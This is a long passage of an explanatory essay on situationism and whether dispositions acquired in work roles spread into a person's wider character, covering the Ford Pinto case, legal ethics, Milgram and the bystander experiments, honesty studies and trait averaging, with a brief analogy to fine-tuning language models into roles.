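# Situationism, stable character and whether roles spread into the whole person, in people and in language models

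## What is role spillover, and what does the worry assume about character?

Role spillover occurs when dispositions that a person acquires in a role, usually a job, affect how they act outside it. The opposite is containment, in which the conduct that belongs to the role stays within it. Philosophers and lawyers have worried about spillover since at least the 1970s, because some jobs call for behavior that would be objectionable in a friend or a neighbor, such as casting doubt on a witness who may well be telling the truth. Situationism, the view that features of the situation explain most behavior better than broad character traits do, challenges this worry. If situationism is right, it is unclear what a job could damage beyond behavior on the job. A similar question now arises about language models, which companies also put into roles.

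### A recall coordinator at Ford

Dennis Gioia, now a management professor, coordinated vehicle recalls for the Ford Motor Company in the early 1970s. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992), he describes arriving at Ford in the summer of 1972 with an engineering degree, an MBA and long hair. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and railed against business in his MBA classes. When his friends asked why he was joining a car company, he said he could change it better from the inside.

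A year later he was overseeing about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety, and reading incoming reports for signs of new defects. A few of the reports concerned the Pinto, a small car that sometimes caught fire after a low-speed collision from behind. He filed them without flagging them. Later he saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot and was disturbed enough to bring the case to his department for review. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall. It then became known inside the company that eight of the eleven cars in pre-production crash tests had suffered potentially catastrophic fuel tank ruptures. The group compared the Pinto with rival small cars and concluded that it was the worst of them, but not by much. They again voted against a recall, and so did Gioia. He left in 1975. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, after federal regulators had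 declared them defective.

Decades later Gioia told the journalist Malcolm Gladwell that he had gone in with a strong value system and "got flipped within the space of two years", a remark that Penn State's *Recalling Ford* reproduces. He added that if it could happen to him, it could happen to anybody. His account shows the worry about roles in its simplest form, which is that a decent person takes a job that rewards certain habits of mind and then acquires those habits.

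As evidence of spillover, though, the story is weaker than it seems, because almost all of it took place at the office. Gioia reports two things from outside his work at Ford. He owned a Pinto the whole time he was handling the fire reports, and he sold it to his sister. He also remained convinced that he had voted correctly for several years after he began teaching the case to MBA students, long after he had left Ford, though he now thinks he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. The sale is the more striking of the two, but a belief he formed at work could explain it. If he had concluded there that the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars, he would have believed it at home too, without becoming any less honest or any less fond of his sister.

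### From the lawyer's conduct to the lawyer's character

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom gave the worry its classic form in his 1975 essay "Lawyers as Professionals: Some Moral Issues", which is about what he called role-differentiated behavior. In the passages that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25 Wasserstrom, "Lawyers as Professionals"* quotes, he observes that a role often makes it appropriate to set aside moral considerations that would otherwise be relevant and might even be decisive. Parents do this when they put their own children ahead of needier ones. Lawyers do it in a much wider range of cases. Once a lawyer has taken on a client, the moral worth of the client's aim is mostly not her concern, as long as the aim is legal. She may, for example, draft a will that disinherits the client's children for their anti-war activism.

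Wasserstrom thought that criminal defense justified this amorality and doubted that much other legal work did. More important for spillover, he described the lawyer's condition as something larger than a series of acts. Lee, in *Roles and Moral Irrelevance*, quotes Wasserstrom as writing that "the lawyer's way of being" tends to make irrelevant what would otherwise be morally relevant. The MIT handout quotes him as holding that lawyers must take on definite character traits if the system is to work. He mentions competitiveness, aggressiveness, pragmatism and ruthlessness.

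The move from acts to traits is easy to miss. An adversarial legal system may need ruthless cross-examination, but it does not obviously need ruthless people. A lawyer who could be ruthless only in court would serve her clients just as well, and her family might never see that side of her. Describing her manner as a trait or a way of being suggests that it will spread beyond her work, since most people use "trait" to mean something a person also has at home. That is an assumption about how character works, and nothing about the practice of law establishes it.

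Three years later, the law professor James Elkins made the further claim outright. In *The Legal Persona*, he treats the professional manner as a mask. He thinks the mask commonly comes to dominate the personality, until the lawyer can no longer change it when the occasion requires, whereas in the traditional picture a lawyer's public and private lives barely overlap. This is a clear statement of spillover, but Elkins offers little evidence for it. He says his portrait comes from his own exposure to lawyers, judges, law teachers and students and is not an empirical construct. He also passes on a suggestion by Andrew Watson, who wrote on psychiatry for lawyers, that people choose law partly because it lets them operate from a position of power. If so, a domineering lawyer may well have been domineering before law school.

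### Three claims under one name

People who worry about roles often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that people repeat the conduct of a role outside it, as when a lawyer cross-examines her teenage son about where he was last night. This claim is only about behavior, and her character need not have changed. She may do it because she is tired, or because arguing with an evasive teenager resembles a hearing, and she might stop after two weeks of vacation.

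Another is that the role changes a person's standing dispositions. After twenty years of litigation, the lawyer is more combative, or less troubled by misleading people, than she would have been in another career. Such a change could go unnoticed for a long time if nothing in her life outside work brought it out. To establish it, researchers would have to compare her with her earlier self, or with similar people who took other jobs. They would also have to observe her away from work, because a lasting disposition may show only in court.

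The remaining claim is that the role changes what a person notices, which is how Gioia explains his own case. He denies that he sold out and maintains that his earlier values were genuine, but argues that he lacked a script for acting on them. In psychology, a script is a stored routine that a person uses to recognize a kind of situation and respond to it. The recall office's scripts identified problems by how often a part failed and whether anyone could trace the cause. The Pinto reports were few and had no obvious cause, so they matched the pattern of normal accidents, and he overlooked them. Early in the job he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left somebody at risk. That soon faded, and muted emotion became part of the routine for handling any safety problem. He remembers no strong ethical overtones to the decision. Elkins describes something similar in lawyers, whose legal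 categories act as a perceptual screen. A lawyer who hears that one party to an agreement is seventeen thinks "minor", and a cluster of legal concepts follows.

Gioia's account fits the claim about noticing better than the claim about dispositions. He was revolted as soon as he saw the burned car at the depot, and this moved him to raise the case. If two years at Ford had extinguished his concern for other people's lives, the car would not have disturbed him. He evidently still had that concern, but most of the time nothing on his desk triggered it. It lost its effect at a meeting where colleagues who had not seen the car wondered why he had brought the matter up.

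This is one man's testimony, written years later by a scholar who studies scripts. Gioia concedes that his analysis may look self-serving and lists less flattering explanations, including that he had never held his values deeply and that he was afraid for his job. He also told Penn State that most people who work through the case in his classes conclude that they would have decided as he did. If they are right about themselves, his position explains his votes fairly well, and we have less reason to suppose that Ford changed his character.

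*Malleable Character* (Mejia and Skorburg, 2022) links character to patterns of perceiving, feeling, judging and acting, and presents Ford's culture as having transformed who Gioia was. On that definition, a lasting change in what a person notices is a change of character. Distinguishing noticing from character is still useful in practice, because someone who has stopped noticing may only need an interruption, while someone who has stopped caring is hard to help. Gioia accordingly recommends training that interrupts a familiar routine with a signal to stop and think.

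Failing to notice a moral consideration also differs from noticing it and judging that something else outweighs it. Wu (2025), in *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers*, argues against Wasserstrom that the lawyer's role does not detach her from ordinary morality if, as the philosopher W. D. Ross thought, ordinary morality consists of several duties that people must weigh against one another. A lawyer who weighs her duties this way still sees the witness's distress but decides that her duty to the client matters more. She would presumably have less to unlearn at home than a colleague who no longer sees the distress.

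### Global traits, local traits and the puzzle

Whether a changed disposition can spread depends on what dispositions are like. Suppose a real estate agent tells buyers that a rival offer is coming when there is none. If he did this last spring, does it now and will do it next year, his conduct has temporal stability, meaning that he behaves similarly when the same kind of situation recurs. If he also lies on his tax return and to his wife about his evenings, his conduct has cross-situational consistency, meaning that he behaves similarly across different kinds of situation where honesty is relevant. Conduct can have a great deal of temporal stability and very little cross-situational consistency, as when an agent lies to buyers for thirty years but never to the tax office.

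A global trait is a disposition that shows itself reliably across very different kinds of situation, and most people mean this kind of trait when they call someone dishonest. A local trait is just as stable over time but appears only in a narrow kind of situation, as with the agent who lies only to buyers. The philosopher John Doris has argued that people are mostly collections of local traits that need not be consistent with one another, a view known as fragmented character. On this view, it would not be surprising if the same agent deceived buyers, kept scrupulous tax records and told his wife the truth about money but not about his drinking.

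How narrow a local trait has to be is open to dispute. Mejia and Skorburg argue, from research on organizations, that most people have traits that are consistent across situations within the organization they work in but local to it. An agent who misleads buyers, pads his expenses and takes credit for colleagues' sales, but is honest with everyone outside work, would fit that description. His dishonesty is clearly contained, though it is a rather broad trait.

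The fear that the job will make him a dishonest man goes further. It seems to depend on his having a single trait of honesty, at work and at home, so that damage in one place would show in the other. More generally, the fear that a role will corrupt the whole person seems to depend on people having a unified character. Situationists doubt that most people have one, and they cite experiments in which minor circumstances, such as being in a hurry or finding a dime, affected whether people helped a stranger. If people have no unified character, it is unclear what a role would corrupt.

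Mejia and Skorburg point out that Gioia is an awkward case for both sides of that argument. His history before Ford does not fit a vicious character, and the influences on him were unlike a dime found in a phone booth, which comes once and by chance. Employed Americans spend on average over 42 hours a week at work, where their bosses, colleagues and pay often push them in the same direction for years. Such sustained influence might build a disposition, while a passing influence would only sway a single choice. How far that disposition would extend is a separate question.

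### The same question for language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of writing, which teaches it to continue text as many kinds of author would, including careless and dishonest ones. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further and so changing its weights. In fine-tuning by examples, they adjust the weights so that the model's output resembles sample responses. In fine-tuning by reward, a person or another program scores the model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

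The result is usually a model with a recognizable persona, meaning a pattern of traits and manner that it displays. Calling this pattern a persona does not imply that there is somebody behind it. The default persona is the assistant character that appears when nobody has assigned the model a role.

Suppose a company wants a model to collect debts. It can write a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that tells the model what role to take or how to behave. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the instruction is gone once the company deletes the text. The company can instead fine-tune the model on the conversations of successful debt collectors. This changes the weights, and the model uses those same weights when somebody asks it for help with a wedding speech. The fine-tuning won't necessarily make the speech menacing, because training can also teach a model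 to press people only about unpaid bills.

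## What did the situationists argue, and do their experiments hold up?

John Doris in 1998 and Gilbert Harman in 1999 did the most to bring the case against broad character traits into recent moral philosophy. Both relied on experiments that social psychologists had run decades earlier, most of them about whether people would help or hurt a stranger. They argued from the results that most people lack global traits such as compassion. If so, most people have no such traits for a job to damage. The argument depends on the experiments, and some of these have held up much better than others.

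### From experiments to a claim about character

Harman and Doris argued against Aristotelian virtue ethics, which puts good character at the center of morality. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) objects to the old idea that how well a person behaves depends more on character than on circumstance. In the chapter *Character and Consistency*, he divides that idea into three claims: traits are consistent across situations, they are stable over time, and people with one good trait tend to have others. He accepts only a version of the second.

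The reasoning behind the rejection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

1. If most people had the traditional virtues and vices as global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving as those traits lead us to expect.
2. Suitable experiments do not show this.
3. Therefore, most people do not have the traditional virtues and vices as global traits.

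The first premise does not require a compassionate person to help every time, but Harman and Doris expected her helping to depend on things that matter morally, such as how badly someone is hurt, and not on whether she has just found a coin. They also expected that she would not go on hurting someone who is screaming. The same reasoning applies to vices. A thoroughly callous person would not help even when helping is easy, yet in several of the experiments most people helped under favorable conditions.

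Doris allows that a few people may be truly virtuous and a few truly vicious, and he does not think that behavior is erratic. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), he imagines a person who reliably helps a stranger when she has just found a dime in a phone booth and reliably fails to help when she has not. Her conduct is perfectly stable over time, and someone who knew about the dimes could predict it, but she has two local traits where we expected one global trait.

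Harman originally went further, writing in a passage quoted in *A Response to Harman* that "it may even be the case that there is no such thing as character". Ten years later, in *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), he was more cautious. He says that social psychology does not demonstrate that there are no character traits, though he thinks it should undermine our confidence that there obviously are. Doubting that people have global traits is much weaker than concluding that most people lack them, and only the stronger conclusion counts against the worry about roles.

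Defenders of Aristotle most often reply that virtue is rare, as both he and Plato thought. This reply may well save virtue ethics as an account of how people should live. But it does little for someone who worries that a job in law or sales spoils ordinary people's virtue, because anyone who makes it concedes that most people never had that virtue.

### Milgram's shock experiments

Between 1960 and 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested about 1,000 volunteers from around New Haven, including postal clerks, salesmen and engineers, who thought they were taking part in a study of memory. A rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and an accomplice of Milgram's the "learner". The teacher sat at a shock generator in a separate room and had to punish each wrong answer with a shock 15 volts stronger than the last. The shocks were fake, and the learner's protests came from a recording.

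In the fifth version, which philosophers cite most, the learner mentioned his heart trouble at 150 volts and demanded to be let out. By 270 volts he was screaming, and after 330 he no longer responded. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter went through a series of prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 men in this version, 26 (65 percent) continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Six of the other 14 stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released.

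*Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, the chapter in which Doris reviews the experiments, puts most weight on how much the result changed when Milgram changed the setting:

| Version | Went to the maximum |
|---|---|
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 3% |
| Experimenter gives orders by phone | 21% |
| Teacher presses the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30% |
| Standard version (experiment five) | 65% |
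| Someone else gives the shocks and the participant assists | 93% |

Chance is very unlikely to have put nearly all the cruel volunteers in the last group and nearly all the kind ones in the first. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders once the shocks reached 150 volts, and the participants stopped there or one step later.

Other researchers obtained similar results in the following decades. Full obedience was 63 percent among Jordanian adults and 85 percent in a German study. In a Dutch version from the 1980s, Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers had participants give a test to a supposed job applicant while making fifteen scripted, disparaging remarks about his performance. The participants knew that the remarks might make him fail and keep him from getting the job, and they heard him become more and more upset. Even so, 22 of 24 made all of them.

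Critics have long suspected that Milgram's volunteers saw through the deception. About a year after the experiment, he sent them a questionnaire, and 80 percent of those who answered said they had thought the shocks were certainly or probably real. This is fairly reassuring, because people who had obeyed had a motive to say they had doubted the shocks. Charles Sheridan and Richard King removed the deception by having participants give real shocks to a puppy, and 77 percent obeyed to the end, some of them in tears. These participants can't have doubted that they were causing harm, though to a puppy rather than a person.

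Another criticism is more damaging to Doris's use of the study. His argument works only if the pressure on participants was slight, since everyone already accepts that extreme pressure can overcome good character. He describes the pressure as polite insistence without threats or penalties. But he also reports the psychologist John Darley's observation that the experimenter improvised, apparently adapting his prods to get as much obedience as he could from each person. A determined official who has an answer to every objection is a much stronger influence than a fixed script, and most people have little practice in defying someone like that.

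The obedient participants may still have felt compassion. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin. Some philosophers have suggested that their compassion was outweighed by another disposition that is often a virtue, such as obedience to legitimate authority. That would make them more like Wu's lawyer, who sees the witness's distress but decides that something else matters more, than like someone who no longer sees it. Compassion that yields so readily to a stranger in a lab coat is still not the robust trait Doris was looking for, though he doubts that these people habitually shocked their friends and families.

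### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

In 1969 Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin invited Columbia University students to take part in a market research study. A young woman handed out questionnaires and went behind a curtain. The students then heard a loud crash and her cries of pain, which were on tape. Of the students waiting alone, 70 percent offered help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who had secret instructions to do nothing.

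The researchers also had pairs of real participants wait together. If each had been as likely to help as a person alone, both would have done nothing in 9 percent of pairs (0.3 × 0.3). Someone would have helped in the other 91 percent, but someone helped in only 40 percent. Those who stayed in their seats mostly said they weren't sure what had happened or had decided it wasn't serious, and many said they would readily help in a real emergency.

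These explanations are believable because Latané and Darley found the same pattern when the participants themselves were at risk. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it within four minutes, but only one in ten did so when two accomplices carried on writing. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened windows. Each student seems to have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, and callousness toward other people can't explain why they didn't report it.

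In a third experiment, students talking over an intercom from separate cubicles heard one participant apparently have a seizure. All of those who believed they were the only listener went to help, compared with 62 percent of those who believed four or five others were listening too. The students couldn't see one another, so other people's calm couldn't explain the difference. Those who did nothing were visibly upset when the experimenter came in. Latané and Darley concluded that the presence of others had left them unsure whether helping was up to them.

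How far this applies to real emergencies is less certain. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analyzed 219 security camera recordings of aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Philpot's figure is the chance that at least one bystander steps in, while Latané and Rodin's 7 percent is the chance that a particular bystander does. The recordings showed an average of 16.29 bystanders, of whom 3.76 intervened, a little under a quarter. If sixteen bystanders decided independently, each would need only about a 14 percent chance of acting for someone to act 91 percent of the time. The recordings are therefore compatible with a strong tendency not to intervene when others are present.

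They do correct the popular belief that a crowd won't help a victim. A fight in the street is also much less ambiguous than a crash behind a curtain, and nobody on the street has instructions to sit still. The laboratory studies are good evidence that a passive companion discourages people from helping when it is unclear what is happening, but poor evidence of how often victims in public get help.

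### A dime and a late start

The most startling result in this literature, and among the least secure, comes from a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. They left a dime in the coin return of some phone booths at a shopping mall and not in others. As each caller came out, a woman dropped a folder of papers in their path. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 stopped to help her (88 percent). Of the 25 who had not found one, only one person helped (4 percent). Doris opened his 1998 paper with this experiment.

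The dime study involved only 41 people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there were problems replicating it. Many other studies do support the underlying idea that people in a good mood help more. In one, Robert Baron found that shoppers were more likely to change a dollar bill for a stranger near a fragrant bakery or coffee shop than near a store with no particular smell. That finding is weaker than a jump from 4 to 88 percent, and it doesn't much threaten ordinary ideas about character, since a compassionate person can be somewhat more helpful in a good mood. The dime study seemed to show that a trivial event could almost entirely determine whether people help, but without a reliable replication we have no good reason to believe that.

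In 1973, Darley and Daniel Batson tested a more believable cause, being in a hurry. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to fill out questionnaires in one building and then walk to another to give a short talk. They told some students that they were already late, some that they were on time and some that they were a little early. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, apparently in distress. Of the students who were early, 63 percent offered help, compared with 45 percent of those who were on time and 10 percent of those who were late.

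Several philosophers deny that we can learn much about compassion from this experiment. A late student had someone waiting for him and may have felt bound to keep the appointment. Doris doubts that this obligation could weigh much against a man's suffering, since the students were volunteers earning $2.50 and had only just met the experimenter. He is probably right that helping the man mattered more, but the late students may never have compared the two obligations. Someone rushing to give a talk may see a man in a doorway without realizing that he needs help. Even the students who stepped over the man, and so must have seen him, may not have realized this, just as Gioia did not recognize the danger to drivers in the Pinto reports.

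On that reading, hurry interfered with what the students noticed, and we can't infer from the result how much they cared. Not noticing would still be a failure of virtue if a virtuous person reliably notices such things. But the reading also implies that most of the same students would probably have stopped if they hadn't been in a hurry.

### The Stanford prison study

In the early 1970s Philip Zimbardo and colleagues built a mock prison in the basement of Stanford's psychology building. From 75 applicants they selected 21 male college students who seemed especially stable and mature, and assigned them at random to be guards or prisoners. The guards were not allowed to use physical punishment, but they made prisoners clean toilets with their bare hands and shut them in a closet. The researchers released five prisoners early because of severe distress, and ended the planned two-week study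 after six days.

The Stanford prison experiment ought to be the central experiment for a report on roles, because its researchers assigned people roles and watched how they behaved in them. Personality tests found no significant differences between the guards and the prisoners, and Doris takes this as evidence that the assigned role, together with the setting, explains the difference in conduct. He adds that the guards had no orders to mistreat anyone and invented much of the cruelty themselves.

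The study can't support that interpretation. Unlike Milgram, Zimbardo's team did not vary one feature at a time, so we can't tell which feature mattered. Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi argued in 1975 that reminders of the artificial setting were everywhere and that the students were acting out what they thought a prison was like. Doris replies that the prisoners' distress was real, and that if the simulation was unconvincing, the pressure was weaker and the cruelty even more surprising.

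His reply overlooks the possibility that the guards were harsh because they gathered that the researchers wanted a harsh prison. If so, they were going along with an authority, as Milgram's volunteers had, and we can learn little from the study about what being a guard does to people. Serious concerns about the study have kept accumulating, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 article by Blum in connection with calls to remove it from psychology textbooks.

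Even a sound version of the study would have left open whether a role spreads into the rest of a person's life. One guard described himself beforehand as a pacifist who could not imagine mistreating another living thing. On the fifth day he tried to force food on a prisoner, and he wrote in his diary that he could not believe it was him doing it. He seems to have acted against his own values while in the role, but this doesn't show how he treated people outside the study afterward.

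### Fear of embarrassment

Situationist psychologists have often contrasted the power of situations with the weakness of anything inside the person, including beliefs, desires and traits. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver rejected this contrast in a 2005 reply to Harman and Doris. A stranger who sits still does not physically stop anyone from getting up. Sabini and Silver argued that people in these experiments are confused about what is happening and held back by fear of embarrassment, and don't realize how strong this motive is.

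The proposal fits several of the results well. A student who pulls back the curtain and finds a woman picking up a few books will look foolish in front of the stranger beside him. A volunteer who refuses to go on with Milgram's experiment has to tell a scientist to his face that he is doing something wrong. The proposal would also explain why the results surprise people, since it is easy to overlook embarrassment when imagining what one would do. When Milgram described his experiment to others, none predicted that they themselves would obey to the end, and they typically expected only 1 or 2 percent of other people to. The proposal works less well for the dime, and for seminarians who were walking alone.

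Sabini and Silver accept that morally irrelevant features of a situation affect what people do, and they do not claim that their reply saves virtue. A person who lets a stranger suffer to avoid looking silly is not a model of compassion. Their reply matters because it brings an apparently broad disposition, fear of embarrassment, back into the explanation. This fear can affect people in a laboratory, at a dinner party and in a meeting at Ford where colleagues wonder why someone has brought up the Pinto. The same fear might lead a person to behave quite differently in each place because the people there expect different things.

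Russell (2009) points out that fear of embarrassment can often motivate right actions, even if acting from it falls short of virtue. This fear kept Gioia quiet, but it might have made him speak up in a recall office where everyone would be ashamed to have missed a dangerous defect.

Harman answers Sabini and Silver partly by restating his claim. They had read him as saying that the data show people have no character of the kind virtue ethics requires. He prefers to say that people often attribute traits on inadequate evidence, which Sabini had already accepted in a 2001 paper with other colleagues. If Harman is right, people could still have broad traits that we are bad at detecting, so Doris is left to defend the stronger conclusion.

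### What single acts can establish

Doris's conclusion is about consistency, but the helping experiments and Milgram's studies observed each person in only one situation, once. Doris concedes that such studies provide no direct evidence about any individual's consistency, so he argues indirectly. Situations have large effects on helping, he reasons, and over a lifetime people meet situations that vary greatly in how much they encourage it, so most people will probably help inconsistently.

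This argument is stronger than it looks. In Latané and Rodin's experiment, 70 percent of people helped when alone and 7 percent helped beside the passive stranger. If the groups were otherwise alike, at most 7 percent of people would help in both conditions, so at least 63 percent would help when alone but not beside the stranger. The same reasoning applied to Milgram's figures implies that at least 62 percent would go to the maximum under orders but not when free to choose the level. The samples were small, so these numbers are rough, but they imply that most people's conduct in such cases changes with the company or the orders.

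The experiments are compatible with stable differences between people, even though the presence of others affects almost everyone. The few who helped beside a passive stranger may be the ones who help most readily everywhere. Only research that observes the same people many times can settle whether they are.

Milgram's variations and the bystander experiments are Harman and Doris's strongest evidence, because their effects are large and other studies found similar ones. The seminarian study adds some support, while the dime and prison studies add very little. Together, the experiments justify believing that most people's decency toward strangers depends heavily on what the people around them do and demand. That makes it risky to infer how a lawyer treats her neighbors from how she treats a witness. The experiments do not rule out that twenty years in court could change her, since Milgram's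 volunteers were in his laboratory for a single session.

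## Can people have stable traits when their single acts are so hard to predict?

Psychologists were testing the same people repeatedly long before Milgram's obedience experiments. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May led an inquiry into children's character at Teachers College, Columbia University. They published the results with Julius Maller and Frank Shuttleworth in *Studies in the nature of character* (1928), which became the classic evidence that honesty is not a single trait. Later psychologists argued that similar figures are compatible with a broad trait of honesty. The disagreement is largely about whether we want to predict one act or the average of many.

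### Tests of schoolchildren's honesty

Hartshorne and May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren, mostly between eight and sixteen, chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. In one test, the researchers collected the children's quiz answers, secretly copied them, and handed them back with an answer key so that the children could mark their own. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another, children had to write inside small circles with their eyes closed, which hardly anyone can do well without peeking. The children also reported their own scores in athletic contests and worked on puzzles that came with coins they could pocket.

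In Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty, the average correlation between one test and another was only about 0.23. A correlation of 1 would mean that a child's score on one test exactly predicted his score on the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it at all. Suppose we guess that whichever of two children was more honest on one test will also be more honest on another. With a correlation of 0.2, and scores that roughly follow a bell curve, we would be right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of specific habits, each belonging to a particular kind of situation.

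The low correlation between tests is better evidence against broad traits than a large change in how many children cheat. Time's *Cheater Children* reported on tests that May gave to 245 children at a Manhattan public school, where 3 percent cheated under close watch. When teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes. Even if more children cheat once the teacher leaves, the same children might still be the most honest in the class. The low correlation suggests that children often changed places in the honesty ranking from one test to the next.

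In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel used such results to challenge the study of personality in general. Fleeson (2004) recounts in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that Mischel reviewed studies comparing people's behavior in different situations, including Hartshorne and May's, and consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so people's behavior in one situation accounted for at most about 9 to 16 percent of the differences between them in another. For example, the most talkative person at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar.

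Mischel still thought that people differ from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his complaint, five years after the book appeared, that readers had widely misunderstood it as implying that people show no consistencies.

### Averages of many acts

Mischel's ceiling applies to single acts and brief tests. One exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows, because too much depends on whether it happens to suit her. One test of honesty has the same weakness. A boy may cheat on it because he slept badly or because his friend is cheating, but these accidents partly cancel out when researchers average many acts.

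The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to work out how long a test should be, gives the size of this effect. Suppose that any two acts correlate at r. Researchers average k acts for each person and compare the result with the average of k other acts. The correlation between the two averages is then

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

To see why, suppose the variation between people in a single act is 1. A share r comes from lasting differences between people, which affect every act, and the remaining 1 − r comes from accidents that affect only one act. Averaging k acts leaves the lasting part at r but shrinks the accidental part to (1 − r)/k. The correlation between two such averages is the lasting part divided by the total, r / (r + (1 − r)/k). Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the formula.

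With r = 0.2, the results are as follows. The last column again assumes a bell curve.

| Acts in each average | Correlation between the averages | How often the person who is more honest on one average is also more honest on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.86 | 83% |

Situationists and defenders of traits can therefore cite the same data. Situationists can point out that we can predict very little about a person's next act from one honest act, and defenders of traits can reply that 25 honest acts are a good guide to the next 25. The situationist's point should guide a teacher deciding whether to leave a particular boy alone with the answer key this afternoon, while a school comparing pupils' conduct over several years should rely on the reply.

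A role's effect on the rest of a person's life may be visible only over the long run. Suppose that ten years of selling houses made an estate agent lie to his friends on 13 percent of occasions instead of 10. No friend could detect the change from one conversation, but over 1,000 occasions it would mean about 30 more lies.

However, averaging more acts from one kind of situation does not make a local trait global. Suppose children's scores on different classroom tests of honesty correlate at 0.4, as do their scores on different party games that measure honesty, but a classroom test and a party game correlate at only 0.1. Two averages of 25 classroom tests each would correlate at 0.94. An average of 25 classroom tests and an average of 25 party games would correlate at only 0.24, and adding more tests and games could not raise this above 0.25 (0.1 divided by 0.4). These children would have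 two stable but weakly related traits, honesty in class and honesty at parties. To find out whether a job has changed someone broadly, researchers would need averages from different parts of that person's life.

More recent studies of cheating found more consistency than Hartshorne and May did, but mostly across similar situations. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) gave 1,916 people three tasks, up to three years apart, in which they could profit from a lie that nobody could trace to them. In a coin-toss task, for example, the researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but they could compare the number of reported wins with the number expected by chance. They also varied the size of the reward and whether it was money or escape from tedious work. Using a statistical model, they found strong consistency in most cases.

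Thielmann deliberately chose similar situations. In *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, she told the Max Planck Society that earlier research had compared very different ones, and she warned against generalizing too freely from one situation to another. A disposition that lasts three years and persists when the reward changes is broader than some of the local traits Doris describes. But in all three tasks, people could lie anonymously and profitably in a study, so the results don't show whether the same people lie to their spouses.

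Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, used more varied tasks. They asked participants to spot differences between pairs of pictures, half of which had no differences, and to report their own results in tests of throwing and strength. How dishonest each person was remained relatively stable across the three tasks. This is some evidence for a broader trait, but the analysis covered only 63 people, mostly sports students at one university. Keller and Kiss (2024), in *Who Cheats?*, suspect that small samples are one reason studies disagree about which adolescents cheat.

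### Ordinary behavior over several weeks

Experience sampling lets researchers follow people outside the laboratory. In the studies William Fleeson describes, participants carried handheld computers for a few weeks. Several times a day they rated their current behavior from 1 to 7 on five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. Fleeson could then plot how often each person had acted at each level of a trait, a curve he calls a density distribution. Someone who is silent at breakfast and loud by evening has a wider curve than someone who is moderately talkative nearly all the time.

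The typical person's curve was wide. An individual's behavior varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other, and about as much as the individual's emotions did. *How Stable, Really?* summarizes later studies in which Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher found that the typical person regularly displayed most levels of most traits. An introvert, then, does act in extraverted ways, but less often than other people do.

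People's averages were much steadier than their single acts. Fleeson found that people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports similar figures, from 0.93 to 0.96, for older people's average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences.

The formula shows how the same people can produce both results. Participants who report five times a day produce 35 reports a week, so a correlation of only 0.2 between single reports is enough to produce a correlation of 0.9 between weekly averages. Fleeson concludes that situationists were right about momentary behavior and their opponents about trends. In *Whole Trait Theory* (2014), Fleeson and Jayawickreme propose that a trait has two parts, a distribution of behavior and whatever psychological processes explain it.

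Fleeson's five traits are mostly not moral ones, and a person can be reliably extraverted without being good. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* applies his approach to 24 morally valued traits, using daily diaries. For 18 of them, people's general trait scores correlated strongly with the average of their daily reports. This suggests that moral traits can work roughly as Fleeson describes. But the evidence is self-reported, and someone who thinks of herself as kind may remember acting more kindly than she did.

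A person's weekly average can be stable even if their character is fragmented. A prosecutor might be harsh at work and gentle every evening, week after week. Her average harshness would barely change, although no single level of harshness describes her. If a new job made her harsher in court and nowhere else, her average would still rise, because work takes up so much of her week. We therefore can't tell from the average alone whether her harshness has spread beyond work.

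### Local or mixed traits

Philosophers disagree about what lies behind these patterns, and their answers have different implications for what a job can do to a person.

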